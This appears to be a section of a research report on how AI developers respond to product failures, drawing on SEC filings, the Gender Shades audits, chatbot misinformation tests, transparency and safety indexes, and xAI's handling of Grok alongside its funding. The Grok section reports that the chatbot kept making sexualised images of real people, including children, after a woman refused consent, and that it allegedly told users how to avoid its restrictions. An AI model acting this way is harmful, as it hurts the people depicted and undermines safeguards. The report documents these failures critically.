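Companies listed on US stock exchanges also have to describe their risks in regular filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. They must include any material risk, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal action if they mislead investors. These filings appear on a fixed timetable, unlike statements to journalists, so researchers can compare what a company wrote before and after a failure.

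Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a large scale in *Whose Risks Count?*. They combined the three databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents. They identified the companies that had provided or deployed each system and collected 18,229 filings from the 328 that report to the SEC. They used language models to assign each incident, and each passage about AI risk in the filings, to one of 24 types, such as privacy violations or false information.

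The researchers had company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. For each one, they checked whether the company's filings already mentioned that type of risk when the incident began, and whether the next regular filing did. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini told a student to die, and the company's filings mentioned that type of risk both before and after. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, and Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk either time.

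Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 44.8 per cent of the incidents. They disclosed it only afterwards in 5.2 per cent, and did not disclose it before or after in the other 50 per cent.

The first figure favors the companies because even a very general warning could count as a match. For example, one incident involving Microsoft's Bing chatbot was matched to the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed." Allmendinger and colleagues examined 94 matches more closely and found that nearly half relied on similarly general language, though most described the kind of harm that had occurred.

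Companies rarely changed their filings in response to a particular incident. In 845 cases, the company's filings covered the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident. The company left the passage unchanged in 45 per cent of these cases, and in another 44 per cent it changed the wording without adding anything about that risk. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. Companies reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent, in their filings.

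Filings changed a great deal over the period, but companies seem to have been reacting much more to the general rise of AI than to their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk, 94 per cent of them in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6 per cent of the 972 followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year.

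A second study used a different method and reached a similar result. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, followed 307 AIID incidents at 21 listed companies for a year. In their filings, the companies specifically described four of the incidents (1.3 per cent) and disclosed a related legal consequence of three more. The researchers checked for missed disclosures by reading all the relevant filings for 40 of the remaining incidents, and found none. The incidents that appeared in filings tended to involve formal legal action or large losses, such as about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors over Cruise.

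Disclosure also varied widely with the type of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues compared system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, with harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. Alphabet had already disclosed the relevant risk for 66 per cent of its system failures but for none of its harms to society. The figures were 61 and 4 per cent at Meta, and 60 and 0 per cent at Microsoft.

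Across all companies, this gap was 61 percentage points. When the researchers randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents from the same year, the gap averaged 25 points. The gap therefore does not arise simply because some companies disclose more types of risk than others.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies mainly disclose harms for which somebody can make them pay. A person whose privacy is violated can sue, for example, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. This fits the economic argument that companies neglect externalities. However, the study did not measure what the incidents cost, so some undisclosed harms may have been expensive.

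The filings show what companies thought investors needed to know, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies responded to failures. A company may fix a fault within hours but leave its filing unchanged because the existing warning already covers it.

Allmendinger and colleagues mention several companies that did change their products, but in response to other pressures. Meta, for example, shut down Facebook's face-recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Disclosure may still have some effect of its own. The paper cites earlier research which found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

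### Comparing rich and poor developers

None of these studies compares the responses of rich and poor developers. Richards and colleagues grouped companies by role and by whether they appeared on a list of 16 large technology firms. Popchanovska and colleagues did not divide responses by company, and Xiao and colleagues did not divide AI companies by wealth.

The studies of filings leave out most developers that depend on private investors, because private companies do not file these reports. Allmendinger and colleagues note that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla excluded 243 incidents because the companies involved were private.

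Eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, had already disclosed the relevant risk in 54 per cent of their incidents, compared with 17 per cent for the other 137 companies. The eight were chosen because they had the most disclosed incidents, so their higher rate is unsurprising and doesn't show that wealthier companies disclose more. Companies that supplied an AI system also disclosed its risks much more often than companies that only used one, whatever their size.

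Being larger could even lead a company to disclose less. A $50 million loss matters to investors in a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but hardly matters to investors in one with $500 billion. Allmendinger and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple in 12 of 72. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Alphabet is also very large and had disclosed the risk in 44 per cent of its incidents. If the argument is right, fewer of a developer's failures will be important enough to report to investors as it grows.

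A fair comparison based on incident records would need several things that the databases lack:

- The developer's finances at the time: how much cash it had, how quickly it was spending it and whether it was about to raise more.
- The date on which the developer learned of the failure. The databases often lack even the date on which the harm began, which Allmendinger and colleagues could find for fewer than half of their incidents. Where they had both dates, the database's date was typically 117 days later, long enough to hide a four-month delay.
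- The number of people using the product, and a later check of whether the failure still occurs.

The researcher would also have to compare similar failures at many companies. Suppose that poor developers restricted a product after 25 per cent of incidents and rich ones after 15 per cent. A study would need about 250 incidents in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, even if all the incidents were independent. Those at the same company are not, because the same managers decide how to respond. Five companies account for 76 per cent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, so the researcher would learn little about the effect of wealth from more incidents at those companies.

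Some of the missing information will become easier to obtain. SpaceX and Anthropic now have to file regular reports with the SEC, so researchers can follow their finances and risk disclosures over time. The reports that companies send to European authorities could help researchers establish when developers learned of serious failures, but only if the authorities share them.

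## Tests repeated after companies were publicly named

Statements and filings rarely show whether a company has repaired its product. Researchers can check by running the same test before and after they publicise a failure. In 2018, IBM reported that an improved version of its face-analysis software misjudged the gender of 3.46 per cent of darker-skinned women. Independent researchers tested the software that August and found an error rate of 16.97 per cent. They counted all of the software's answers, while IBM had counted only those in which it was more than 99 per cent confident.

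Retests can mislead too, since a company may fix only the cases in the test. Products also improve for reasons unrelated to publicity. To measure the effect of publicity, researchers would also have to test companies that weren't publicly named, both before and after the others were.

### The Gender Shades audit

The test of IBM's software grew out of a student project called Gender Shades. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini began it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016, after struggling with face-detection systems herself. In 2018, she and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++.

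Buolamwini and Gebru tested three products on photographs of members of parliament, of whom 45 per cent were women and 46 per cent had darker skin. This mix let them measure errors separately for darker-skinned women, whom all three products misclassified most often.

*Gender Shades* tested facial analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii in May 2017. The three companies received the paper on 19 December, with the company names removed, and had 52 days to respond privately before *The New York Times* named them on 9 February 2018. Security researchers use a similar procedure when they find a software flaw. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

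Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.52% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 16.97% |
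| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.50% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37% |

The three named companies reduced their error rates by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. The companies had not received the photographs, so they could not have trained their software on the exact test, but the published paper explained how to build a similar one.

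IBM was the quickest to act and would rank first in a comparison based only on the date of the first update, but it made the smallest improvement. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that IBM's success rate for darker-skinned women rose from 65.3 to 83.5 per cent, so it still misclassified about one in six.

Competition may have helped in this case. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several rivals together put pressure on each of them, because none wanted to be the one that had not improved. Fixing the failure also made the products more accurate overall, which customers wanted. That makes this an easier case than a failure some users like, such as faked intimate images.

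To reduce such errors, IBM built a new collection of faces from Flickr photographs, but it did so without the consent of the people in them.

### How far Amazon and Kairos serve as a comparison

The two companies that the first audit left out had higher error rates in August 2018 than any of the three it named. But nobody had tested them in May 2017, so it is impossible to say how much they had improved.

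The missing figures matter because the effect of naming is the difference between two changes:

(fall at the named companies) − (fall at the unnamed companies)

The average error rate at the named companies fell 22.5 percentage points, from 30 to 7.5 per cent. The unnamed companies averaged 27 per cent in August 2018. If they also started at 30 per cent, they improved by only 3 points, and naming was associated with an extra fall of about 19 points. If they started at 49 per cent, they improved about as much as the named companies, and naming was associated with no extra fall.

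An error rate of 49 per cent is about what random guessing would produce, so Amazon and Kairos probably did not improve as much as the named companies did. But publicity may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, even though the audit had not named it.

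The results do not suggest that money was decisive. Amazon was similar in size to Microsoft and IBM and had ample funds to fix its software, yet it had the highest error rate of the five companies. Kairos, which had far less money, also lagged. Amazon's result is a counterexample to the idea that wealth guarantees a repair, but only these two companies were outside the original audit, which is too few to show much more.

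Amazon objected to the findings when they became public in January 2019. It argued that guessing a person's gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity, which is what police do with the software, and that the researchers had tested an outdated version.

The first objection is fair, because an error rate on one task does not apply to the other. But there was also reason for concern about matching. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Settling the second objection would require another retest. If a newer version was better, Amazon may have responded to the same pressure as its rivals, but later.

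A group of Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police. In June 2020, after protests across the United States against racism in policing, Amazon paused police use for a year. IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but Amazon's pause came almost two years after the retest, which suggests that the protests prompted it.

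### False news claims in chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims circulating in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated such claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025.

Over the same period, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. They therefore corrected the false claim in 65 per cent of cases, up from 51. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 per cent, a much smaller increase than the headline suggests. The extra questions may also have been harder, since the chatbots had previously avoided them.

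Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the increase in this kind of failure to developers letting chatbots search the web and answer more questions, which also made the chatbots more useful for some purposes. Developers may have made these changes to compete for users, but NewsGuard's test cannot establish their motives.

Results varied widely between companies. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude repeated false claims 10 per cent of the time, Google's Gemini 17 per cent, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 40 per cent each, according to Dataconomy. All four developers were well funded, so funding alone cannot explain the fourfold difference. The Decoder reports that Perplexity, a smaller company, corrected every false claim in 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later.

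NewsGuard did not publish individual scores until September 2025, after the deterioration, so these figures cannot show whether naming companies leads them to improve. Testing that would require comparing the months before and after publication.

A test of whether publicly naming companies affects their chatbots' results would need many months of data. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the share of responses that repeated a false claim or gave no answer fell from 40 per cent in June to 25 per cent in July. The claims change with the news, and some are harder to recognise as false than others. Each chatbot answers only about 30 questions, so a single answer changes its score by more than three percentage points.

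### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers disclose about their models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give a company one point for each of 100 criteria it meets, such as publishing the results of risk tests or explaining how users can report a problem. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

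Changes in the method explain part of both movements. In 2023, the researchers gathered public information themselves. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and companies earned points for facts they had never published. For 2025, the researchers kept nine of the 100 criteria unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest, often making them stricter. Seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before, so the researchers compiled the evidence for another six.

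Comparing companies with each other is safer than comparing averages, because a harder test should lower everyone's score. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Meta lost 29, falling from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, and Mistral lost 37. The new criteria may have suited some companies better than others, but Meta's and Mistral's scores fell so much further than their rivals' that both companies probably became less open.

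Richer companies again did not reliably score higher. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the next two companies were start-ups, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. AI21 Labs had scored 25 in 2023. Meta, which was far richer than either start-up, scored 31, and xAI tied for last with 14.

The three leaders mainly sell to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. That fits the argument in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that business customers will pay to avoid accidents.

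There is some evidence that scoring companies prompts them to disclose more. After the researchers sent companies their provisional scores in 2025, the companies corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they prevent model theft, despite promising the US government to take such measures. By the end of the 2025 round, 8 of 13 companies had disclosed their precautions, some in response to the index. However, the two studies did not cover the same set of companies, and describing a precaution is much easier than repairing a dangerous product.

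### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit chaired by Max Tegmark, asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices. The institute says it wants the grades to create reputational pressure that offsets the commercial pressure to put profit first. The panel's overall scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table compares the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

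| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

Six of the seven companies improved over the year. Compared with the December 2025 edition, however, only Meta's letter grade had risen, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen.

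The measure itself changed less than the transparency index did. The institute kept 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. Most of the panel also stayed the same. But each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, so a small change in a score may reflect a change in how the experts weighted the indicators.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a more detailed safety framework and carried out more tests. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the panel failed it on current harms, citing Grok's production of sexualised images, including images of children. xAI also did not return the institute's questionnaire, for the first time since the first edition. Its lower score reflects both Grok's output and how little xAI told the institute, so retests of Grok's image tools are better evidence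 than the score of whether xAI fixed that failure.

xAI and Anthropic both raised large funding rounds early in 2026, but over the year xAI's score fell sharply while Anthropic's hardly changed. Meta, which could pay for its AI work from its other businesses, improved its score. Too much else happened in those months to isolate the effect of funding from these three cases.

High grades also partly reflect how much paperwork a company produces. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents, cannot verify what companies say in them, and acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A rich developer can afford more staff to write policies and answer questionnaires. One indicator records whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a political position rather than a safety measure.

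The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous, yet none of the four had a lower overall score than a year before. A company's overall score can therefore hold steady or rise even when it retreats on one important point, if it improves on several smaller ones.

### Flaws reported by outside researchers

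Scorecards appear once or twice a year, while outside researchers find new faults all the time. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, developer programmes for receiving reports, and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. It also proposes a shared system for sending each report to every company it concerns. Many flaws affect several developers at once, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). A researcher who tells only one developer may leave the same weakness in its rivals' products.

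Few developers publish all the arrangements needed for such reports. The 2025 transparency index includes seven criteria on monitoring after release. These cover, among other things, whether a developer pays people who find flaws, explains how to report a flaw, and states when it would take legal action against researchers.

| Criteria met, out of seven | Companies |
|---|---|
| 7 | IBM |
| 6 | Writer |
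| 5 | AI21 Labs, OpenAI |
| 4 | Amazon, Anthropic |
| 3 | Google, Mistral |
| 2 | Meta |
| 0 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |

Some of the richest companies are near the bottom, and two start-ups are near the top. The four companies with no points had not submitted reports, so the researchers may have missed some of their arrangements. These criteria also cover only what developers publish, and a company with a good reporting policy may not fix flaws any faster than one without.

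Tests that use a developer's confidential information could reveal more, but the developer usually has a say in how they are done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside testers get this information through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. The developer can influence when the test takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published, and this may still be true when evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model finished only after the model had been widely used within the company. By then, any flaw the testers found could already have affected OpenAI's staff and systems.

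For Gender Shades, the public can see when each company received the report, when it released an update and how much the error rate fell. The public would learn less from a single retest of today's chatbots, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

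## Grok and xAI's funding, 2025 to 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised billions of dollars within months of several public failures of its chatbot, Grok. Some commentators took this as a sign that investors did not care about safety. Whether they are right depends largely on when the investors committed their money, which was sometimes weeks before xAI announced it. The case also offers something close to a retest, because reporters and Apple checked Grok after xAI said it had dealt with the most serious failure.

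### Political failures in 2025

Grok replies to users in public on X. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers, included a new instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said that a former OpenAI employee had added the instruction, that Musk had played no part, and that the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

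In May 2025, Grok began bringing up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed "an unauthorised modification", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Soon afterwards, venture capital firms including Sequoia bought into xAI through a tender offer, according to Gizmodo's *VC Men Pour $250 Million Into Musk’s ‘White Genocide’-Obsessed AI Business*. Investors in a tender offer usually buy from existing shareholders such as staff, so xAI may have received none of the money.

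On 8 July, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. X's chief executive resigned the next day (GBH, 2025), although the timing alone does not show that the posts were the reason. According to Semafor, Musk admitted the posts were a mistake and said users had manipulated a chatbot that was too eager to please.

xAI began deleting the posts the same day. On 12 July, it apologised and gave a more technical explanation. An update to the software around the model, live for about 16 hours, had let extremist posts by X users influence Grok's replies. xAI said it had removed the code responsible and redesigned the system. The company had acted quickly each time, but each repair dealt with a single cause, and a different political failure had followed the first two within about three months.

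Also on 12 July, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had invested $2 billion in xAI, according to Fortune (2025). Quartz lists the $2 billion as part of a round that xAI had raised in June, before the posts, so the investment does not appear to have been a show of support after them.

The funding reported that September is a better guide to what investors thought. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) names the Qatar Investment Authority and Prince Al Waleed bin Talal's holding company among the investors. Ten weeks had passed since the antisemitic posts, so these investors must have known about them. They could also have thought the fault was fixed, since xAI had apologised and changed the software. Their investment shows that a past scandal did not put them off, but it does not show that they would have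 ignored one still in progress.

In November, a proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI did not win enough support from Tesla shareholders, Quartz reported. The shareholders may have had reasons for caution other than Grok's safety failures, including Musk's role in running both companies.

### Sexualised images of real people

xAI gave all users tools for generating and editing images in December 2025, according to a later lawsuit by Virginia described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Users soon found that they could give Grok a photograph of a real person and receive a version in a bikini, in underwear or with no clothes. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) cites researchers' estimate that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in little more than a week. About 23,000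 of them, or one in 130, showed children. Almost 30 per cent of the images of children that the researchers found were still on X a week or more after someone had flagged them.

Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Grok publicly that she did not consent to such images. According to Hinchliffe, Grok acknowledged this in its reply but continued to produce images of her, which became more explicit.

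xAI said nothing for days, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported on 2 January. An apology did circulate in Grok's name, for a sexualised image of two young girls that it dated to 28 December. But Grok had written the apology at a user's request, and xAI had not posted it. Musk put the responsibility on users and warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

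On 9 January, xAI restricted image generation and editing on X to paying users. Virginia later argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable". Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in the two days after the change.

xAI announced stronger measures on 14 January. It said it would block requests for sexualised images of real people, and would stop users from generating such content wherever it was illegal, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026). Musk said around this time that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. That statement does not directly contradict the researchers' estimate, because they counted sexualised images, a category that can include children in underwear or swimwear.

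If xAI learned of the problem on 28 December, it took 12 days to impose its first restriction and 17 days to announce the broader ones. The company may have known earlier, in which case it took longer.

Later checks found that the measures had reduced the problem but not ended it. In February, Reuters reported that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users told it that those people had not consented. St. Clair had described the same failure in early January. In April, NBC News found that Grok was still publicly producing sexualised images, including images of actors and pop stars. These checks are weaker evidence than the repeated Gender Shades tests, because the reporters did not test Grok with the same set of requests before and after the change. They still show that the failure recurred after xAI said it had acted.

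### Apple's private threat

Apple could cut off new iPhone downloads of X and Grok faster than most regulators could. In January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both apps from their app stores. Their letter, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, contrasted the companies' inaction with their "speedy decisions" to remove other apps.

Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok from the App Store. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* draws on a letter that Apple sent to the senators and NBC News later obtained. Apple reviewed revised versions of the X and Grok apps and decided that X had largely resolved its violations but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and told the developer to make more changes or risk removal, according to the extract quoted by MacTech (2026). Apple accepted a later version.

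After Apple refused xAI's first fix, xAI offered another, which is the clearest evidence that outside pressure changed the product. Later press checks suggest that the version that satisfied Apple was still incomplete.

### Whether investors ignored the images

On 6 January, three days before its first restriction, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. It had aimed for $15 billion, according to the announcement, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *xAI Raises $20B Series E* (2026). The named investors were Valor Equity Partners, Stepstone, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and Baron Capital, with Nvidia and Cisco as strategic investors. Pixel Envy's *CSAM Generator xAI, Run by Elon Musk, Raises $20 Billion* quotes a total of more than $42 billion raised by xAI, so this round supplied nearly half.

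Hinchliffe wrote that the timing "shows where priorities lie". Schroeder's *Elon Musk's xAI raises $20 billion as Grok is investigated for deepfakes* carries the blunter line "Investors seemingly didn't mind those sexualized deepfakes." The table lists the funding alongside the other events.

| Date | Grok's images and xAI's response | Governments and Apple | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | | | Investors hear the terms: $15 billion at a $230 billion valuation |
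| 25 November | | | Deadline for allocating the round |
| 19 December | | | Expected closing date |
| 28 December | Date given for the image of two young girls | | |
| 2 January 2026 | xAI still silent | | |
| 6 January | | Investigations already under way | xAI announces $20 billion |
| 9 January | Image tools on X limited to paying users | | |
| 10–11 January | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
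| 14 January | xAI announces broader restrictions | California opens an investigation | |
| January, exact dates unknown | xAI revises the Grok app | Apple rejects an update and threatens removal | |
| 2 February | | | SpaceX buys xAI at a reported $250 billion |

xAI probably arranged most of the money before the scandal. Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, gave investors the terms on 18 November, 40 days before the date in Grok's apology, according to Republic World's *Musk’s xAI In Advanced Talks To Raise $15 Billion* (2025). Newsio's *Musk’s xAI to close $15 billion funding round in December* (2025) gives the deadline and the expected closing date, both from unnamed sources. Musk had called an earlier report of the $15 billion round "False". An investor who agreed to these terms in November could not have been reacting to images that Grok made in late December.

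The extra $5 billion is harder to interpret. It would be strong evidence that the images did not deter investors if they added it in the first days of January, but no evidence of their reaction if xAI accepted it in November because too many investors wanted shares. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reports that the deal had been in the works for months, but xAI did not say what each investor contributed or how much of the total was debt. The round may also have missed its December closing date, which would have given investors who had not yet signed a chance to withdraw.

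At least one investor may have joined later. TBPN Digest's *xAI* lists a $3 billion investment in the same round by Humain, a Saudi AI company, shortly before the SpaceX merger. But Humain may have promised the money earlier.

Newsio describes the $230 billion as a pre-money valuation, meaning xAI's value before it received the new funds. Adding the $20 billion raised gives $250 billion, the same value that SpaceX reportedly put on xAI when the two merged in February. On these figures, the scandal did not lower xAI's price. But Musk ran both companies, so the merger price is a poor measure of what an independent buyer would have paid.

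No named investor is known to have commented on the images. *The latest on Grok's gross AI deepfakes problem* reports that *The Atlantic* contacted several of xAI's largest backers and they said nothing. Nvidia, Google, Apple, Oracle and AMD, which supplied xAI with technology or other services, were also silent, although Apple was threatening in private to remove the app. An investor could have pressed xAI in private too, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

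Some investors had reasons not to press xAI hard. Valor's head, Antonio Gracias, is a friend of Musk and a former Tesla director. Nvidia sells the chips that xAI planned to buy with much of the money it raised. Fidelity and Baron manage other people's savings and had less obvious reasons to stay quiet.

The restrictions look more like a response to legal and public pressure than to pressure from investors. Journalists had been reporting on the images for at least a week before the 9 January limit, and several investigations had begun. OPB presents that limit as a response to official action, including the Indonesian and Malaysian bans, but those bans came just after it and before the broader restrictions of 14 January. xAI also promised to stop some content only where it was illegal, which suggests that the law influenced what it was willing to change. Press coverage and official action grew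 together, so their effects can't be measured separately.

### The merger and the prospectus

After SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, people who won claims over Grok's failures could collect damages from a much larger company, but its investors would hardly notice most of the costs. SpaceX was also preparing a prospectus for its share offering.

Reuters reviewed the document in April, and SpaceX filed it publicly on 20 May. SpaceX warned that investigations into Grok's images could lead to lawsuits and the loss of some markets, "which has occurred in the past". It also disclosed class actions alleging that Grok had made sexualised images of minors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that most company filings are less specific about AI failures.

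SpaceX also warned in the prospectus about features that xAI had chosen to offer. It said that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could lead to regulatory action, litigation and limits on distribution "through certain partners", according to PC Gamer. An adult mode is not a safety failure in itself, and xAI had added age limits and other safeguards. But SpaceX continued to sell the mode while telling investors that it increased the company's legal risk. In March, Musk had defended a permissive standard: "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine."

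*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for litigation losses as of December, partly because of complaints about Grok. That sum could bankrupt a small developer, but it was only about 0.03 per cent of the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was reportedly seeking. Even a tenfold increase would have made little difference to a shareholder.

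Grok's reputation could matter more to investors than these legal costs. SpaceX told them that AI made up 93 per cent of a $28.5 trillion potential market, mostly in business applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). A bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier has little need for Grok's "spicy" mode and good reason to avoid a developer under criminal investigation. If SpaceX depended on such customers, it would have a stronger commercial reason to fix Grok. However, the $28.5 trillion is an estimate of possible demand and is little guide to who was using Grok at the time.

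### Objections before and after the listing

Shareholders who disliked SpaceX's handling of Grok would have had little power to change it. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that shares in one class carry ten votes each and that Musk will control every matter requiring shareholder approval. The company also planned to use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules.

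SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, warned investors about SpaceX's valuation, transparency and governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the IPO because of "troubling gaps" in the company's books.

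SpaceX listed on 12 June anyway and raised $75 billion. Four days later, SOC complained to the SEC that the filing had left out the departure of most of xAI's co-founders and Musk's own statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) notes that SOC owned no SpaceX shares. SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

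These reported objections were about whether buyers of the shares had enough information and protection. The people shown in Grok's images needed the product to refuse to generate those images. Investor scrutiny can help them indirectly by exposing legal risks, but investors who read about those risks can still decide to buy the shares at the offered price.

That is probably what many buyers did in June. They knew far more about Grok than investors had the previous November, and they still invested $75 billion. This is the best evidence in the case that the failure did not stop investors from funding the company, but it is weak evidence that they approved of how xAI had handled it, because they were also buying rockets, satellites and an internet service.

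### The state lawsuits

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by US states over the images. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SpaceX had told investors in an October filing that Virginia was considering legal action. By then xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence.

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges in a lawsuit that Musk and colleagues saw that sexual content could set Grok apart from its rivals, so they removed standard safeguards "to push its lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. The suit also quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage.

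The two states say xAI misled consumers about its fixes. The company had claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and announced limits in January. According to Virginia, users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent through Grok's separate app and website, and the company was slow to act when users openly shared ways around the limits. The states also allege that Grok can still make such images and tells users how to avoid its restrictions.

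No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. Both attorneys general are Democrats, and OPB reports that their suits rely heavily on journalists' investigations, so the suits do not independently confirm the press's findings. SpaceX and X did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Their public position in January was that they had added safeguards and that users who made illegal content were responsible for it.

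Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. A court would have to find 300,000 such violations for the penalties to reach $750 million, or 1 per cent of what SpaceX raised in June. The states also want the companies to give up any illegal profits and judges to ban the practices. A ban could matter more than the money, as the loss of its California permit did for Cruise.

### What the case can show about cause

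xAI's record disproves the idea that a well-funded developer will always repair a serious failure. A shortage of money cannot explain why the first restriction took 12 days, or why reporters could still obtain sexualised images in April.

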